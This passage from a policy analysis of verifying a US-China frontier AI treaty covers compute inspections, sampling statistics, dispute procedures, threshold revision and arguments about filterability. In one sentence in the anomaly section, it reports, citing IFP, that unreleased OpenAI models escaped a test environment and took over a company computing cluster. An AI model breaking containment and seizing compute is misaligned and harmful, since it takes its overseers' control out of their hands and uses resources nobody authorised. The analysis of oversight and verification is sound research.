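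*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published in November, is a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. It divides verification into methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discusses how to organise research that both countries could trust. It does not claim that a workable arrangement exists, and it calls for more testing and contact with public authorities. Its main value is the collaboration itself, since participants at the Berkeley workshop had concluded that China had essentially no research community working on AI verification for treaties.

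Britain and Norway designed equipment for inspecting warheads together, which showed that two countries can develop an inspection device jointly. They were allies, though, and Norway had no warheads to protect. American and Chinese engineers could begin with simple parts, such as the optical splitter and the one-way link, which reveal nothing about either country's models. Building the same open design in both countries would test whether joint research produces trust before either has to share sensitive details.

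All the plans face a shortage of people. IFP says that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. If a program funded every project at once, the projects might compete for the same engineers, so the order of funding matters. It would be sensible to fund taps, a small audit cluster and an independent team of attackers first, because the minimum design depends on all three and a first test needs only a few servers.

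### What only negotiators can settle

Researchers can calculate what each choice would require, but governments have to make it. For example, the right sampling rate depends on how much a government expects to gain by cheating, which engineers cannot measure. Suppose a violation touches 0.1 percent of the Prover's records and every audit of a bad record exposes it. The Verifier needs about 1,600 audits for an 80 percent chance of catching the violation, and 4,600 for a 99 percent chance. An 80 percent chance may deter a government that expects to gain half of what it would lose if caught, but it may not deter one that expects cheating to decide a war.

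The parties also have to decide which chips and countries to cover. American and Chinese developers use a great deal of compute abroad. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best current Chinese model, on NVIDIA chips it rented in Thailand. Inspectors who could enter only data centers in the United States and China would have missed that run. The two governments would need the right to inspect data centers in countries like Thailand, or a rule that makes each developer's home state responsible for what the developer does abroad.

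Any threshold has to mean the same thing on different equipment. The test-ban negotiators of 1960 set a limit in seismic magnitude, which would have allowed much larger explosions in Nevada than in Kazakhstan. A limit on operations has the same weakness if one chip uses 16-bit numbers and another uses 4-bit numbers, because operations on shorter numbers are faster and use fewer resources. The agreement would need a conversion table, and each side would want values that favored its own chips.

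Access will be harder to negotiate, because the same cluster may serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. Excluding military sites would leave an obvious place for forbidden work, but including them would expose where each government keeps its most sensitive computers. A compromise might let inspectors count the chips at military sites and confirm that some are switched off, without auditing the jobs on the rest. The agreement would have to account for possible forbidden work on the unaudited chips.

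The parties also have to decide who supplies the equipment and who writes the standards for it. Dong objects in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that safety assessments of American models rely mainly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products. Chinese negotiators could make the same complaint about taps and audit software. The missile inspectors of 1988 brought their own equipment and let the host examine it. With the minimum design for data centers, the two sides can each bring their own processors and compare results, but they still have to agree on the few parts that both must inspect.

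### From an anomaly to an accusation

An anomaly is any result that the declared work does not explain, such as a hash that fails to match. The cause may be cheating, an ordinary fault, or a machine that the Verifier rigged to embarrass the Prover. Even when a job was undeclared, the government may not have known about it. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and took over one of the company's computing clusters. Inspectors would have recorded that as undeclared work, although nobody at OpenAI had ordered it.

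A single mismatch is poor evidence for any of these explanations. Take the earlier example of two million checks a day and an honest fault rate of one in a million, which gives two false alarms a day on average. A Prover whose cheating adds one more mismatch a day would be impossible to identify from one day's results. Random faults add up more slowly than steady cheating:

| Period | Expected from faults alone | Typical random variation | Expected with cheating |
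|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | ±1.4 | 3 |
| 10 days | 20 | ±4.5 | 30 |
| 30 days | 60 | ±7.7 | 90 |
| 100 days | 200 | ±14 | 300 |

After 30 days the excess is nearly four times the typical variation, which would rarely happen by chance if the faults were independent. A bad batch of memory chips could cause many faults together, so investigators would still have to look at the machines. The calculation also depends on knowing beforehand how often faults occur without cheating. A Prover could plant faults during the trial period to make three a day look normal, and then cheat at that rate. Both sides should therefore measure faults on their own copies of the equipment before they agree on a normal rate.

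Negotiators could combine Cankaya's idea of further disclosures in an agreed order with physical inspection:

1. The audit facility repeats the check. If the mismatch disappears, both sides record a fault.
2. The Prover preserves the machines and records, and has a fixed time to explain.
3. Engineers from both countries examine the full records inside the sealed facility.
4. Inspectors visit the servers, while the operator covers unrelated equipment.
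5. A joint commission decides whether the cause was a malfunction, unauthorised use or a breach by the state.

The deadlines would have to depend on the size of the site. A site with a hundred thousand chips could exceed the sample limit in under 12 days, so a 30-day review would leave time for two forbidden runs. The agreement could require the operator to switch off the suspect machines during the review. But the Verifier could hurt a commercial rival by raising baseless doubts, so the agreement would also need to limit such requests or require compensation when they proved unfounded.

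The commission will sometimes fail to agree, so an AI agreement needs a fallback for the tap and the audit cluster, like the right to open the canister during the scanner dispute of 1990. One option is to wipe all memory on the suspect machines. This would remove a hidden model but also destroy evidence that it had been there, so it would suit a case in which both governments cared more about ending the danger than assigning blame.

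### The first months under an agreement

Inspectors would begin with a baseline, a first complete record of chips, cables and normal operation at each declared site. They would count and wipe the machines, watch the operator load approved models, and only then record reference power traces. Otherwise, they might record a forbidden job as normal work. A large site could do this one section at a time, as long as inspectors blocked transfers between the wiped machines and the others.

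The parties could install the measures in the order they become ready, starting with counting and seals, then adding taps at the boundary and audit racks, and finally taps between chips. Until all of these are in place, intelligence agencies would have to do more of the monitoring. IFP expects this if governments make a deal before the targeted technology is ready, and it wants American agencies to start tracking foreign compute now. The parties could also begin with a stricter limit on activity and relax it as each measure comes into service, which would give operators a commercial reason to help the installers.

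Hardware would change before installation was finished, so the agreement's main text could state what inspectors must be able to establish and leave the list of approved equipment to a technical annex. Negotiators would have to decide what happens when a company introduces a chip that the annex does not cover. If the company could use the chip immediately, inspectors would always lag behind new hardware, but requiring joint approval first would let the rival government delay a competitor's product. A fixed review period, during which the company could provisionally use a small number of the chips, would limit both problems.

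The threshold would need revision as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, while IFP says that training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year. After two years, a limit equivalent to today's 10^26 operations would be about 1.1×10^25 at the slower rate and 10^24 at the faster one. Lowering the threshold on an automatic schedule would avoid yearly negotiations, but the parties would have to agree on a rate, and any error in that rate would have a larger effect over time.

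### When better monitoring exposes more

Daley's War on the Rocks article gives the best reason to expect all this to fail. He considers an agreement much like the sample rule, meant to warn each side about the other's large training runs. Each state wants enough access to be sure that its rival complies, but that access can also reveal weaknesses in the inspected state that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. The conflict is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. A missile silo has one purpose, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and Daley places AI clusters somewhere between the two.

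More frequent reports would let inspectors detect a forbidden run sooner, but they would also reveal more about the company. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips reports only the number of operations it has performed since its last report. A forbidden run could pass the sample limit 12 days after a quarterly report, and inspectors would not get the next one for another 11 weeks. Weekly reports would be fast enough, but 52 numbers a year would let a rival see when the company starts large jobs and how often its equipment fails. The rival could learn much more by combining them with satellite pictures and hiring records, and could keep them until it had better software to analyse them.

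Daley adds that these difficulties make each other worse, because limiting what inspectors learn leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement at home can use to demand still more access. He proposes a requirement he calls filterability, meaning that inspectors should receive only evidence of compliance, and the inspected state should be able to check that they receive nothing else. He thinks no one has yet proven that this is possible for AI clusters against a hostile government.

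Experience with warheads and missiles only partly supports Daley's view. CargoScan measured a missile stage without imaging most of it, and neutron experiments in 2016 compared objects without recording their shape, so both filtered out the secret information. But each measurement was brief and covered one object, while monitoring a data center would produce years of linked results. A sealed facility that issued a weekly yes or no would reveal far less than one that issued a weekly count, provided nobody had rigged it. Whether Daley is right therefore depends largely on the results of tests that engineers can run before any talks.

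### Tools, tape measures or politics first

Participants in the Berkeley workshop disagreed about whether finished tools would persuade political leaders. Some thought they would, because the usual argument for racing ahead is that rivals cannot trust one another, and verification would address that directly. Others replied that governments currently think the rewards of faster AI outweigh the risks, and that tools alone would not change this. The history of the test ban supports the doubters, but finished instruments probably helped negotiators conclude that treaty sooner, and AI negotiators might not have the 38 years it took.

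Scher and Thiergart argue for physical inspection because it could start while better tools are still being developed. The missile inspectors worked mainly with a tape measure and a rod in their first year, and their treaty held. But their rule was simple enough to check with those tools. A chip count suits a cap or a halt and would provide the baseline for any later agreement, but it cannot show how long a permitted cluster spent on one model.

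Others would settle the politics first, or not attempt a treaty yet. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an argument that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible now, and that the two countries should take safety measures in parallel. Daley likewise says that verification cannot create an interest in restraint. A government that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival. The Shenzhen summit fits this view, since the leaders found it easier to endorse human control than to discuss inspections.

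The two-year wait for rules on the missile scanner makes it doubtful that engineers could supply the equipment soon after a political bargain, which is a reason not to wait for one. In their present dialogue, the two governments could at least discuss which measures they would consider using and whether a third party should do the auditing, as IFP recommends. Neither would have to promise to limit AI, and engineers would learn which designs were worth building.
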